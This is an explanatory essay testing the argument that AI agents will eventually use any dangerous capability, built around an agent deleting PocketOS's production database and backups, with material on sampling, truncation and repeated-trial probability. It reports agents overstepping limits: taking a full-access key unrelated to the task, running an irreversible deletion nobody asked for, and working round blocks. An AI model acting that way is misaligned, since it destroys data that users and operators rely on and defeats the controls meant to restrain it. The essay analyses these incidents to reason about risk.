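# The claim that AI systems will eventually use their dangerous capabilities

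## The claim and what it says

The claim that AI systems will eventually use their dangerous capabilities rests on an argument from probability. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, generate text partly by chance. Some people conclude that if people use such a system often enough, it will eventually do anything it can do. If they are right, a developer or a government could judge a system by what it can do, without the harder work of finding out what it tends to do.

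A recent and much-discussed statement of the argument followed an accident at PocketOS, a small American company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 Cursor, an AI agent that writes code and runs commands for developers, deleted the company's production database, which its customers relied on, and the backups. Cursor was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day on the social network X, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It looked for an access key, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data.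 The request took nine seconds to delete the storage volume that held the production data.

Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in Railway's account of the accident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company had since recovered all the data and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Crane blamed Cursor, whose advertised guardrails had failed, and Railway, whose interface carried out a destructive request without asking for confirmation. Critics answered that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, Crane replied that he never gave the agent that access and that the agent found it on its own.

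The argument from probability appeared in an April 2026 Hacker News discussion among programmers about Crane's post. A commenter writing as maxbond started from the premise that "every sequence of tokens is possible", a token being a word or part of a word. From this the commenter drew a version of Murphy's law: every failure "not prevented by a strong engineering control will happen eventually". The sequences an agent can produce include one that destroys the production environment, however its instructions are worded.

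The exception for engineering controls matters because, without it, the claim is that any action an AI system can take will occur, given enough interactions. Another commenter objected that engineers happily accept a failure less likely than a meteorite strike, and gave the example of hash collisions, in which two different files yield the same short digital fingerprint. In reply, maxbond said that somebody has analysed the hash function and proved how rare collisions are, and that such a proof is itself a strong engineering control. Instructions to a model come with no such proof. Later, maxbond conceded that the premise about token sequences is not literally true of a real model on a real computer, but defended it as a mental model that leads people to build safer systems. A further participant explicitly mentioned repetition, writing that "with enough tries these outcomes will happen".

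### How text becomes action

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step known as sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 draws, which is why the same question can get different answers on different days. (Some products draw only from the likeliest tokens and set the probability of all others to zero, which bears directly on whether every sequence is possible.)

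The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the token that opens a deletion command, and 99 percent to each of the 39 tokens that complete it. The command then has a probability of about 7 in 100,000, and nearly all of the improbability comes from the opening token. Several differently worded commands might delete the same volume, so the probability of the action is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that would perform it.

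If a chatbot prints a command to delete a database, nothing is deleted until a person runs the command. An agent has a second program around the model, which developers call a harness. One participant in the Hacker News discussion said that the model only generates tokens, while the harness gives it a text list of the available tools and carries out any tool call it writes. The harness then adds the tool's result to the text, and the model continues from there. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that an agent with such tools can search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services. At PocketOS, the model wrote a command, Cursor ran it, and the command sent the access key to Railway. Railway's server accepted the key and deleted the volume, as it would have for an engineer or an automated script.

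Instructions also reach the model as text. The ones at PocketOS, as the agent later quoted them, included never guessing and never running destructive commands in git, which stores successive versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Such rules make the model less likely to produce a forbidden command, but they don't stop the harness from running one that the model does produce. Crane himself eventually described such instructions as "advisory, not enforcing". The model generated the "confession" he published in the same way, as a likely continuation of a conversation in which a user demanded an explanation. The confession is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, though it is fair evidence of which rules the model had been given.

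### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. If a system can take an action, some output that performs it has a positive probability.
2. Each interaction is a fresh chance, and the chance does not shrink towards zero.
3. Interactions are numerous enough.
4. So the action will occur.
5. So people should judge risk from capability alone.

The claim requires that the chance not shrink, because a positive probability in every session is not enough to make the event certain. Suppose that the probability of a deletion is 1/4 in the first session and halves with each session after that. The chances add up to 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, which comes to 1/2, and the probability that a deletion ever happens cannot exceed that sum, even if the sessions go on forever. *Inevitable Actualization* (Schock, 2025), a preprint that makes a related argument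 about the universe as a whole, gives the more exact condition that an event occurs with probability one over an unbounded series of trials if its chances add up to infinity. Schock limits how far the trials may depend on one another and makes an exception for irreversible states. A chance that stays above some fixed level greater than zero satisfies the condition, but one that falls because engineers repair the system after each failure may not.

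The final step, from "the action will occur" to "judge by capability alone", needs separate treatment, which requires distinguishing the word "capability" from three others.

### Capability, propensity, opportunity and exposure

Capability is what a system would usually succeed at if it tried, under reasonable conditions. "Tried" is shorthand and implies nothing about wishes or intentions. The agent at PocketOS was capable of deleting a storage volume, since it wrote a valid request and the volume disappeared. Anyone could have checked this beforehand by giving the agent a spare volume and a key, asking it to delete the volume, and counting how often it succeeded. Tests of dangerous capability work in broadly the same way.

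Propensity is how strongly a system tends to behave in a given way in a given kind of situation. The situation at PocketOS was a routine task, a credential that did not match, and a standing instruction not to guess. Measuring propensity there would mean counting how often, in a thousand such sessions, the agent deletes something and how often it stops to ask. One accident shows little more than that the propensity is above zero. Systems with the same capability can differ widely in propensity. A participant in the Hacker News discussion had run tests in which something blocked a deletion that the workflow called for, and reported that Claude 4.6 was more likely to find a way round the block, while GPT 5.4 was more likely to stop and ask. These trials did look at propensity, but they were informal and reported without figures, and the user had asked for the deletion, whereas Crane had not.

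Opportunity consists of the tools, permissions and access that let an output have an effect in the world. The agent had a harness that ran its commands, a key on the disk that gave access to the whole account, and an interface at Railway that deleted volumes immediately. Crane had created the key to manage web domains, and complained that every key Railway issued gave full access in practice. Abdelwahab disputed this, saying that keys limited to one workspace or project existed, though he admitted that the steps for creating a key did not make the choice obvious. Within about a week, Railway had changed the interface. According to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), customers can now reverse a deletion for 48 hours, whoever or whatever requested it. The model's capability and propensity had not changed, but the same request would no longer destroy the data immediately.

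Exposure is the number of interactions in which the behaviour could occur. A session in which the agent tidies up documentation on a machine with no key in reach doesn't count. For PocketOS, exposure was the number of times its agent met an obstacle with a powerful key in reach. For the companies that sell the agent and the model, it is the total across all their customers, which must be far larger. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, described a similar earlier accident in which an agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when developers make no changes. The programmer Herb Sutter, in *Poll*, writes that he regularly hears of agents deleting production data, or acting after an explicit instruction to take no action. Such reports are good evidence that the behaviour recurs, but they don't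 show how often it happens per session because they leave out the sessions that went well.

Even a controlled setting does not automatically give a failure rate. In Shapira's *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks with agents that had email accounts and file systems and could run system commands, and documented eleven case studies of failure. Some of the interactions were adversarial, so dividing eleven by the number of interactions would not give the rate for ordinary use.

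### Why judging by capability alone is a further step

In these terms, the "can" of premise 1 covers both capability and opportunity. Premise 2 is about propensity, which must persist from one interaction to the next, and premise 3 is about exposure. The last step of the argument keeps only capability from these premises.

The first four steps don't justify that. Suppose two agents are equally able to delete a database and have the same access. Agent A does it unasked in one session out of 100,000, and agent B in one out of 10 billion. Both satisfy the premises, and over an endless run of sessions both will delete a database. Judged by capability alone, they are equally risky, but A can be expected to cause 100,000 times as many deletions over the same number of sessions.

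The last step requires a further assumption, either that differences of this size do not matter or that nobody can measure them well enough to rely on them. The first assumption is hard to believe. The second is a serious position, but it does not depend on the rest of the argument. A cautious planner who expects most dangerous capabilities to go unused could still plan around capability, because capability is what they can check.

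The Hacker News commenter maxbond concluded from the accident that traditional engineering rigour matters more than ever, and did not go on to claim that AI systems will eventually use their dangerous capabilities. The controls in question work mainly by limiting what an agent can reach. On that view, two equally capable agents behind different controls carry different risks.

### What "eventually" can mean

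The conclusion that an action will "eventually" occur can be read in at least three ways, and a person can accept one and reject another. Suppose agents A and B from the earlier example are used at a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day, the chances stay constant, and the sessions are independent.

Given unlimited time, both agents will delete the database with probability one. One defender of the claim in the Hacker News discussion made a similar argument, that across all runs any sequence can be generated and so can eventually be selected. But this does not tell an engineer when to expect a deletion, and the average wait for agent B is 10 million days, or more than 27,000 years. Another participant recalled a physics teacher who said that a chair has a calculable chance of levitating, turning a somersault and landing gently, but that this would not happen before the heat death of the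 universe.

The two agents pose very different risks within a product's life. Over three years the company runs about 1.1 million sessions. Agent A can be expected to delete the database 11 times in that period, so at least one deletion is almost certain. The chance that agent B deletes it even once is about 1 in 9,000. But if agent B's vendor serves 10 million sessions a day across all its customers, the chance of at least one deletion among them over the same period is about two in three. The vendor should therefore expect a deletion, even though each customer can reasonably ignore the risk. Conditions may also well change within three years, since one well-publicised accident led Railway to change its interface within days.

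The remaining reading is "soon enough to matter for a decision". Suppose the company is deciding whether to give agent A access to the production database for a two-week job, or 14,000 sessions. The chance of a deletion in that time is about 13 percent, so the prediction "it will happen" would probably be wrong. Most companies would still refuse access if the data could not be recovered, though some might grant it if they could undo a deletion for 48 hours. The decision depends on the probability over the period in question, the size of the loss and the cost of preventing it. These factors are enough to justify the advice to keep an agent away from a key that can destroy the business, even if the action were never certain to occur.

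## Whether a model gives every action some chance

A short proof shows that an idealised language model gives every possible text a positive probability, so premise 1 holds for such a model. But many products run another program on the model's probabilities before the text is chosen, and that program can set a probability to exactly zero.

### Why the formula never gives zero

Before each new token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A score can be any number, positive or negative, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

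p(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, T is a setting called the temperature, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential function, exp, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the given power, and the result is positive for any finite power. The numerator is therefore positive and the denominator is a finite sum of positive numbers, so every token has a probability above zero, however low its score.

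Temperature controls how strongly the probabilities favour high scores. For example, a token that scores 9.21 below the most likely token is 10,000 times less likely than it at a temperature of 1, 100 million times less likely at 0.5, and only 100 times less likely at 2. Lowering the temperature therefore shrinks an unlikely token's chance very quickly but never removes it. At a temperature of exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so programs conventionally choose the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

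A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive. In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) state formally that any finite sequence of tokens has a positive probability in any context. Their definition of a recurrent language model includes transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots and agents. The Hacker News premise that every sequence of tokens is possible is therefore correct for these models, if the program that chooses the tokens draws from the full set of probabilities.

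Suppose that a command to delete a storage volume takes 20 tokens. Given the tokens before it, each of 19 tokens has a probability of 0.9, and the remaining one has a probability of 0.0001. The probability of the whole command is then 0.9¹⁹ × 0.0001, or about 1.35 in 100,000. That is rare, but it could easily happen on a busy service.

Training also works against very small probabilities. The model's loss on each word during training is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, and this loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) argues that models therefore spread a little probability over every word. It treats a model's output as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a nearly uniform one. If the uniform part has a weight of at most 20 percent,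 the paper's illustrative figure, and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, the uniform part gives any one word at most about 4 in a million. The token at 1 in 10,000 is 25 times more likely than that, so on this account most of its probability would have to come from text in which such commands really do follow.

The shrinking chance that premise 2 has to exclude can arise even within a single text. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) describes a small network whose chance of ending the text starts at one half, drops to about 0.27, then 0.12, and keeps falling exponentially. The chance is never zero, yet the text ends with a probability of only about 0.70 and otherwise runs on forever. Du and colleagues prove that transformers can't behave like this. Welleck and colleagues explain that bounding a network's internal numbers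 prevents it by keeping the chance of ending the text above some fixed level greater than zero. The same reasoning applies to every other token.

The minimum probability can be extremely low, though. If no score is ever more than 20 away from zero, the formula guarantees each token in a vocabulary of 50,000 a probability of only about 1 in 10²², and a 20-token command only about 1 in 10⁴⁴¹. Predicting whether an agent will delete a database requires the actual probability, which the theorem doesn't give.

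### What truncated sampling removes

Sampling from a model's full set of probabilities tends to produce bad text. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, became incoherent when they sampled from it this way. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. Their remedy, nucleus or top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. The older top-k method always keeps the k most likely tokens.

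Top-k sampling removes nearly all possible texts. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible texts of 20 tokens for a vocabulary of 50,000. With k set to 50, about 9.5 × 10³³ remain, or one in 10⁶⁰. A participant in the Hacker News discussion who builds transformers for a living objected that top-p at 0.95 is the common approach, and that most of the paths an agent might take are therefore literally impossible.

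In the deletion command example, suppose that at the step where the rare token would come, the model gives 0.70 to a token that begins a question to the user, 0.20 to one that begins a look at the configuration file, and 0.06 to one that begins a second login attempt. These add up to 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 keeps only these three and sets the probability of every other token to zero, including the rare one at 0.0001. The command's other nineteen tokens become likelier. If the kept set at each of their steps adds up to exactly 0.95, each rises from 0.9 to about 0.947, and their combined probability rises from 0.135 to 0.358. But the whole command still has zero probability in this context, because its probability is the product of all its tokens' probabilities and one of them is zero.

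A rare token can remain available where the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Hewitt and colleagues report that top-p sampling with GPT-2 allows more than ten thousand different words after "The". A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 might well be allowed there, so the same token can be possible at one point in a text and impossible at another.

Truncation can remove something that the model would otherwise be certain to do. Welleck and colleagues constructed a network that always ranks the end-of-text token last, but eventually ends its text with probability one if the program samples from all tokens. If the program drops at least the lowest-ranked token at each step, the text never ends. They also trained ordinary recurrent networks, an older design, and found that truncated sampling produced some texts far longer than any in the training data. They fixed the problem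 by exempting the end-of-text token from truncation.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that greedy decoding is the extreme case of truncation, because it keeps only one token. In the example, the agent would ask the user the same question every time, even if the identical context were repeated a billion times, provided the arithmetic came out the same each time. Fixing the starting point of the random number generator has a similar effect while still allowing sampling, because a computer's random numbers come from a formula. Hydari and Iqbal note that a run with the same model, context, settings and generator state will repeat exactly if the numerical conditions also match.

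The last objection is that computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, the exponential of anything below about −104 rounds to zero. Programs normally subtract the highest score from every score before applying softmax, so a token scoring more than about 104 below the highest gets a probability of exactly zero, even with no truncation. The random number used to pick a token also has limited precision. A 32-bit random number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a token with a probability much smaller than 1 in 4.3 billion may have no value that selects it.

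Limited precision refutes the literal statement that every sequence is possible, but it hardly matters for safety. It removes only tokens at the very bottom of the probability distribution, and a well-formed command to delete a volume rarely includes one. Truncation is the more important objection because it also removes tokens well above the bottom.

### Why dangerous actions often survive

Truncation selects tokens by likelihood, regardless of harm. Finlayson and colleagues prove that, if a model's errors stay within a certain bound, a high enough threshold keeps only tokens that could occur in human text, though it also discards some that could. This makes for readable prose, but it can also leave in a command to delete a database, because people write such commands and they are common in manuals and scripts.

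The dangerous command may also be almost identical to the one the user wants. Suppose an agent has to delete a staging volume, and the correct and disastrous commands share nineteen tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. They differ only in the name of the volume, where the model gives 0.90 to staging and 0.06 to production. With full sampling, the disastrous command has a probability of 0.135 × 0.06, or about 0.8 percent. Under top-p at 0.95, staging alone falls short of the threshold, so the program also keeps production and raises its probability to 0.0625. With the other nineteen tokens scaled up as before, truncation nearly triples the probability of the disastrous command, to about 2.2 percent.

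A small change in the figures reverses this result. If the model had given 0.96 to staging and 0.04 to production, the program would have excluded production and the risk in that context would have been zero. Hewitt and colleagues criticise top-p sampling for this behaviour. GPT-2 Large gives a probability of 0.96 to "Trump" after "Donald" at the start of a document, so top-p at 0.95 excludes every other continuation. Truncation is an unreliable safeguard because it removes an error with a probability of 4 percent but makes one with a probability of 6 percent more likely.

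An agent can also perform the same action in many ways. It can delete a volume through the hosting company's interface, with a command-line tool, or by writing and running a cleanup script, and each of these has many wordings. The probability of the action is the sum of the probabilities of all these routes. If truncation eliminates 199 out of 200 routes, and the last has a probability of one in a million, the action still has at least that probability. Someone would have to rule out every route to show that the action is impossible. But the theorem no longer guarantees that any route remains possible. Under truncated sampling, premise 1 becomes a factual claim about particular actions, and it could be true of some and false of others.

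Under greedy decoding, an agent gives one fixed response to each context, but it hardly ever meets exactly the same context twice. The context includes the conversation so far, the files the agent has opened, search results, error messages and often the time of day. Chance therefore comes from the situations that users and computer systems produce, rather than from the sampling of tokens. Whether any of those situations leads to a deletion is again a factual matter. An agent could in principle respond badly to one context in a million, or to none that will ever arise.

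Identical requests can get different answers under greedy decoding because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used for running models. Just above 1.0, this format can only represent numbers in steps of about 0.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up when it adds 1.0. If it adds them to 1.0 one at a time, each is less than half a step, so the total stays at 1.0.

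The order of additions depends partly on how many requests a server processes together, so other customers' traffic can change a word in someone's answer. Horace He explained this in September 2025 in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. His main finding, quoted in Willison (2025), is that hosted models' outputs vary chiefly because the load on the server varies, and with it the size of each batch of requests.

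Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running four small models under greedy decoding on twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. The results varied most for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. The competition has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by more than three points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation in both accuracy and length disappeared in that test.

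Rounding mostly affects greedy decoding when the top tokens are nearly tied. In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues give an example in which the model gave "know" 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent on one set-up, while on another "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64. Shifts of this size can't lift a token with a probability of 0.01 percent above one with 70 percent. They can change the rest of the text, because the changed word becomes part of the context for everything after it, an amplification the paper describes as chaotic. But each token in the new text also ranked first at its own step. Rounding therefore makes greedy decoding somewhat unpredictable without making every sequence possible.

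Engineers can remove this source of variation too. Thinking Machines released code that made one open model, Qwen3-8B, give the same output every time for the same input. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the method into SGLang, a program for serving models. Karelin and colleagues point out that deterministic methods are usually slower, and doubt that complete determinism is practical for the largest models. A deterministic agent can also still be unsafe, because if it responds to some context by deleting the database, it will do so every time that context comes up.

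The Hacker News commenter maxbond conceded that some sequences of tokens are impossible but still assumed, as a working rule, that any sequence could occur, partly because the dangerous tokens are nearly the same as the desired ones and so are likely to survive truncation.

That defence is convincing for deleting a database, because an agent that manages storage has to write deletion commands, and a wrong command may differ from the right one by a single plausible token. It is much weaker for actions unlike the agent's ordinary work, such as a long and unusual sequence of steps that no user has asked for. The rare tokens needed for such a sequence may fall outside the kept set at several points, and the argument doesn't show that a route remains. The statement is a sensible working rule for setting permissions, but it doesn't justify the general conclusion that any action an AI system can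 take will occur.

### Possible output and capability

Suppose a program picks 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, with each token equally likely. The probability that it produces one particular 20-token command is about 1 in 10⁹⁴. The command is a possible output, and so is every other 20-token text, including the correct answer to any question that can be answered in that length. Nobody would say the program is capable of administering a database or answering those questions, since it would practically always fail.

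A transformer with random, untrained weights also uses softmax, so it gives every finite text a positive probability. If a positive probability were enough for capability, every model would be capable of everything that text can do. The theorem applies to the untrained transformer exactly as it applies to the most advanced model, so it can't be used to distinguish a dangerous system from a harmless one.

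Information in the context can make an output that was possible but very unlikely easy to produce. For example, if an access key is made of 32 random characters, each with 16 possible values, a model that has never seen the key can only guess it, with a chance of about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. Once an agent opens a file that contains the key, as the agent at PocketOS did, it can reliably copy the key.

A system may also be able to do something that its ordinary sampling never starts. In the first deletion example, top-p sampling reduced the chance of the command to zero by cutting one token. If that token is the first in the command and a user types it, the agent will produce the other nineteen with a probability of about 36 percent. If the user instead asks the agent to delete the volume, the first token may itself become the most likely one. The agent had the capability throughout, and a million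 ordinary sessions without a deletion would not have shown that it lacked it.

A system can have some chance of completing a long task and still be very unlikely to do it. If a task takes 1,000 steps, all of which must be right, a system that gets each step right with a probability of 0.99 completes the task about once in 23,000 attempts. At 0.999 per step, it succeeds about 37 percent of the time. Both systems have a positive chance of success, but only the second is close to being capable of the task. Real agents do better than this calculation predicts when they can notice and correct their errors or when the task has more than one solution, and worse when an early mistake is irreversible or misleads them later.

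The theorem covers only the tokens that the model writes. An agent's task also depends on whether the harness accepts that output, whether outside systems carry out the request, and what they return.

The probability of a harmful effect is therefore the probability of each output multiplied by the probability that this output has the effect, summed over all outputs. If the agent has no opportunity to cause the effect, the second probability is zero for every output. For example, if the only key an agent can access can manage web domains but not delete volumes, and the server enforces that limit, the server will reject even a correct deletion command, however many times the agent sends it. An agent that found a more powerful key would have a new opportunity.

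## How repetition turns a small chance into a large one

A dangerous command that survives truncation may still be very unlikely in any one session. According to premises 2 to 4 of the argument, repetition makes up for this, because each session is a fresh chance and there are a great many sessions. The calculation is simple if every session has the same chance p of the action and no session affects another. One session passes without the action with probability 1 − p, so n sessions all do with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the action happens at least once is what remains:

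P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np), because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. The chance of at least one occurrence therefore depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of occurrences. If np is far below 1, that chance is roughly np.

| Chance per interaction | Interactions | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one |
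|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 in a million | 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3 | 95% |
| 1 in 10³⁰ | 36.5 trillion (a billion a day for a century) | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | about 1 in 27 quadrillion |

After a million tries, there is still a 37 percent chance that a one-in-a-million event has not happened. The chance that it has happened reaches 50 percent after about 693,000 tries. Premise 3 requires interactions to be "numerous enough", and the table shows that this means a few times 1/p. A popular service quickly reaches a few million interactions, but no service will ever reach 10³⁰.

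The formula assumes that the interactions are independent. Even if they aren't, the chance that an action happens at least once can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, a rule called Boole's inequality. An action with a chance of 1 in 10³⁰ each time therefore stays negligible over that century, however the interactions influence one another. But the near certainty at the other end of the table may not hold if the interactions are linked.

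### The falling ceiling

One commenter in the Hacker News discussion thought the whole argument belonged in the last row of the table. Molecules also move at random, the commenter wrote, so by the same reasoning people should expect their ceilings to disintegrate any day. A chance of 1 in 10³⁰ is about the chance that 100 fair coins all land heads. For a ceiling to disintegrate this way, far more than 100 molecules would have to move in the same direction at the same moment, which is so unlikely that nobody needs to plan for it.

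Others replied that ceilings do fall unless people take precautions. One cited the Code of Hammurabi, the Babylonian laws of about 1700 BC, which prescribed death for a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner. But those ceilings fell because of rot, leaks or bad workmanship, which are far more likely than a coincidence among molecules. The objector similarly remarked that when a ceiling fails, nobody says basic physics made it inevitable. The objector also agreed that connecting a language model to a production database is stupid, because current models aren't reliable enough.

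The neighbouring exchange about meteorites and hash collisions contained a better reply. One participant asked how anyone knows the probability, and another said that whoever uses a model is responsible for making sure the probability really is that small. The commenter maxbond doubted that anyone could list every way an agent might fail, because people use agents for tasks that involve ambiguity and judgement. Engineers can calculate that random molecular motion won't bring down a ceiling, but nobody has produced a comparable calculation for an agent.

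Reports of agents deleting databases are enough to reject the comparison for that action. If the chance were 1 in 10³⁰ per session and agents had run a trillion sessions, the chance of even one such accident would be 1 in 10¹⁸, yet there are several reports of them. The reply is weaker for an action that no agent has ever taken. The lack of a proof that p is tiny is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that p is large, and the table shows that the prediction "it will happen" depends entirely on whether p is tiny or large.

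### Chances that change over time

A real system's chance of failure rarely stays the same for years. Developers retrain models, customers change permissions, and people find new uses for the product. Émile Borel and Francesco Paolo Cantelli worked out what happens to an unending series of events with changing chances in the early twentieth century, and two results carry their names:

- **First Borel–Cantelli lemma:** if the chances of the events add up to a finite total, then with probability one only finitely many of the events occur. This holds whether or not the events are independent.
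- **Second Borel–Cantelli lemma:** if the chances add up to infinity and the events are independent, then with probability one infinitely many of them occur.

A finite total doesn't mean that nothing happens, only that the events stop at some point.

Whether a failure is certain in the long run depends on how fast the yearly chance falls. Suppose that the chance of a failure is 1/2 in year 2, 1/3 in year 3, 1/4 in year 4 and so on, independently each year. The chance of reaching the end of year N without a failure is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × (N−1)/N, which equals 1/N. This is 1 percent at the end of year 100 and keeps falling towards zero, so a failure is certain in the long run. If the yearly chances are instead the squares of these, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability that no failure ever happens is one half. Premise 2 is therefore stronger than the argument needs, because even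 a yearly chance that shrinks towards zero makes a failure certain if it shrinks slowly enough.

If the yearly chance falls faster, the total risk can stay small forever. A chance that halves every year adds up to only twice its starting value, so one that starts at 1 percent comes to 2 percent over all time. A constant 1 percent a year would reach 63 percent within a century. If the halving stops at 0.01 percent a year, perhaps because engineers can't find the remaining faults, a failure becomes certain over unlimited time. But the chance within the first century is still only about 3 percent, so that remaining chance makes little difference to anybody planning for the next hundred years.

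These yearly chances depend on both the chance per session and the number of sessions. If engineers halve the chance per session every year while use of the product doubles, the yearly chance stays almost the same. A safer model can therefore cause more accidents than the one before it because more people use it.

The second lemma also fails without independence. Suppose that one coin toss decides whether a failure happens every year or never. Before the toss, the chance of failure is 1/2 in every year, so the chances add up to infinity, yet there is an even chance that no failure ever happens. A more general version of the lemma handles this by using each year's chance given everything that has happened before it. With probability one, failures go on forever if those updated chances add up to infinity, and otherwise they stop. In the coin example, the updated chance after the first year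 is either one in every year or zero in every year.

### A flaw in every copy

AI systems resemble the coin example because a developer trains a model once and then runs many identical copies. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that training left a flaw that causes a failure in 1 interaction out of 10,000, and that without the flaw this failure never happens. Over a million interactions, a flawed model would fail 100 times on average and is practically certain to fail at least once. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 10 percent, the same as the chance that the flaw exists.

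Using the average rate would give a very different answer. Ten percent of 1 in 10,000 is 1 in 100,000, and a million independent interactions at that rate give a 99.995 percent chance of at least one failure. Both calculations give an expected ten failures, but with the shared flaw, that average comes from a 90 percent chance of no failures and a 10 percent chance of about a hundred.

If a model has a flaw of this kind, the flaw will appear many times, with a 95 percent chance of appearing within the first 30,000 interactions. If those pass without a failure, the chance that the model has the flaw drops from 10 percent to about half a percent. If each interaction instead carried an independent chance of failure, a clean record would not change the risk in the next one. The exception is a flaw that appears only in circumstances that haven't arisen yet, such as when the agent gets a tool it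 hasn't had before. A clean record is then little evidence against such a flaw, and if a vendor gives the tool to all its customers on the same day, a hundred failures could occur before anyone has time to respond.

When the causes of accidents arise separately for each customer, at least one accident is again almost certain. Suppose that 1,000 companies each have a 10 percent chance of leaving a dangerous key where the agent can find it, that an agent that can reach such a key misuses it once in 10,000 interactions, and that each company has 1,000 interactions. About 100 companies will have made the mistake, and at least one accident is almost certain. The accident at PocketOS had both a shared cause and a separate one, since many other firms were using the same model but the misplaced key was the company's own.

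### Repair and retirement

Engineers usually repair a system after it fails. How much this helps in the long run depends on whether they remove the cause or only make it rarer. If a system has 20 flaws, and engineers remove each one the first time it causes a failure, the system can fail at most 20 times, however long it runs.

Partial repairs make failures rarer but may not end them. Suppose that a service has a million sessions a day, that each session has a 1 in a million chance of failure, and that each repair makes the next failure ten times rarer. The average wait is one day for the first failure, ten more days for the second and a hundred more for the third. The fifth comes after about 30 years on average, by which time an unrepaired system would have failed about 11,000 times. The failures never stop in theory, because the chance stays constant and above zero between repairs, but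 the repairs have solved most of the problem in practice. This calculation assumes that repairs don't create new flaws, which is often untrue of software.

Developers also withdraw models from service. A model that handles 10 million sessions a day for two years handles about 7.3 billion in total. If the chance of some action is 1 in a trillion per session, there is a 99.3 percent chance that the model never takes it. In an endless series of equally risky models, one would eventually take the action, after an average of about 137 models, or 274 years. But a developer can only withdraw models that it runs itself. Once it has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, it can't withdraw the copies.

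The idea that whatever can happen will happen is called the principle of plenitude, a name the historian Arthur Lovejoy gave it in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Modality* (1999) traces it through Plato, Aristotle and the Stoics. Jaakko Hintikka, in *Aristotelian Infinity*, attributed to Aristotle the view that no genuine possibility can stay unrealised through an infinite time. Scholars dispute this reading, which would also imply that whatever is always true is necessarily true, and von Barandy (2013), in *How to Save Aristotle from Modal Collapse*, tries to rescue Aristotle from that consequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, ancient philosophers applied the principle to general kinds of things and events, while Aristotle looked for ways to allow for single possibilities that never come about. He gave the example of a cloak that could be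 cut up but wears out first. Similarly, an AI model may be retired before it uses a dangerous capability. Probability theory doesn't support the principle in its general form either, because an event can be possible every year and still most likely never happen, even in infinite time, if its chances over all those years add up to only 2 percent.

### Yampolskiy on permanent safety

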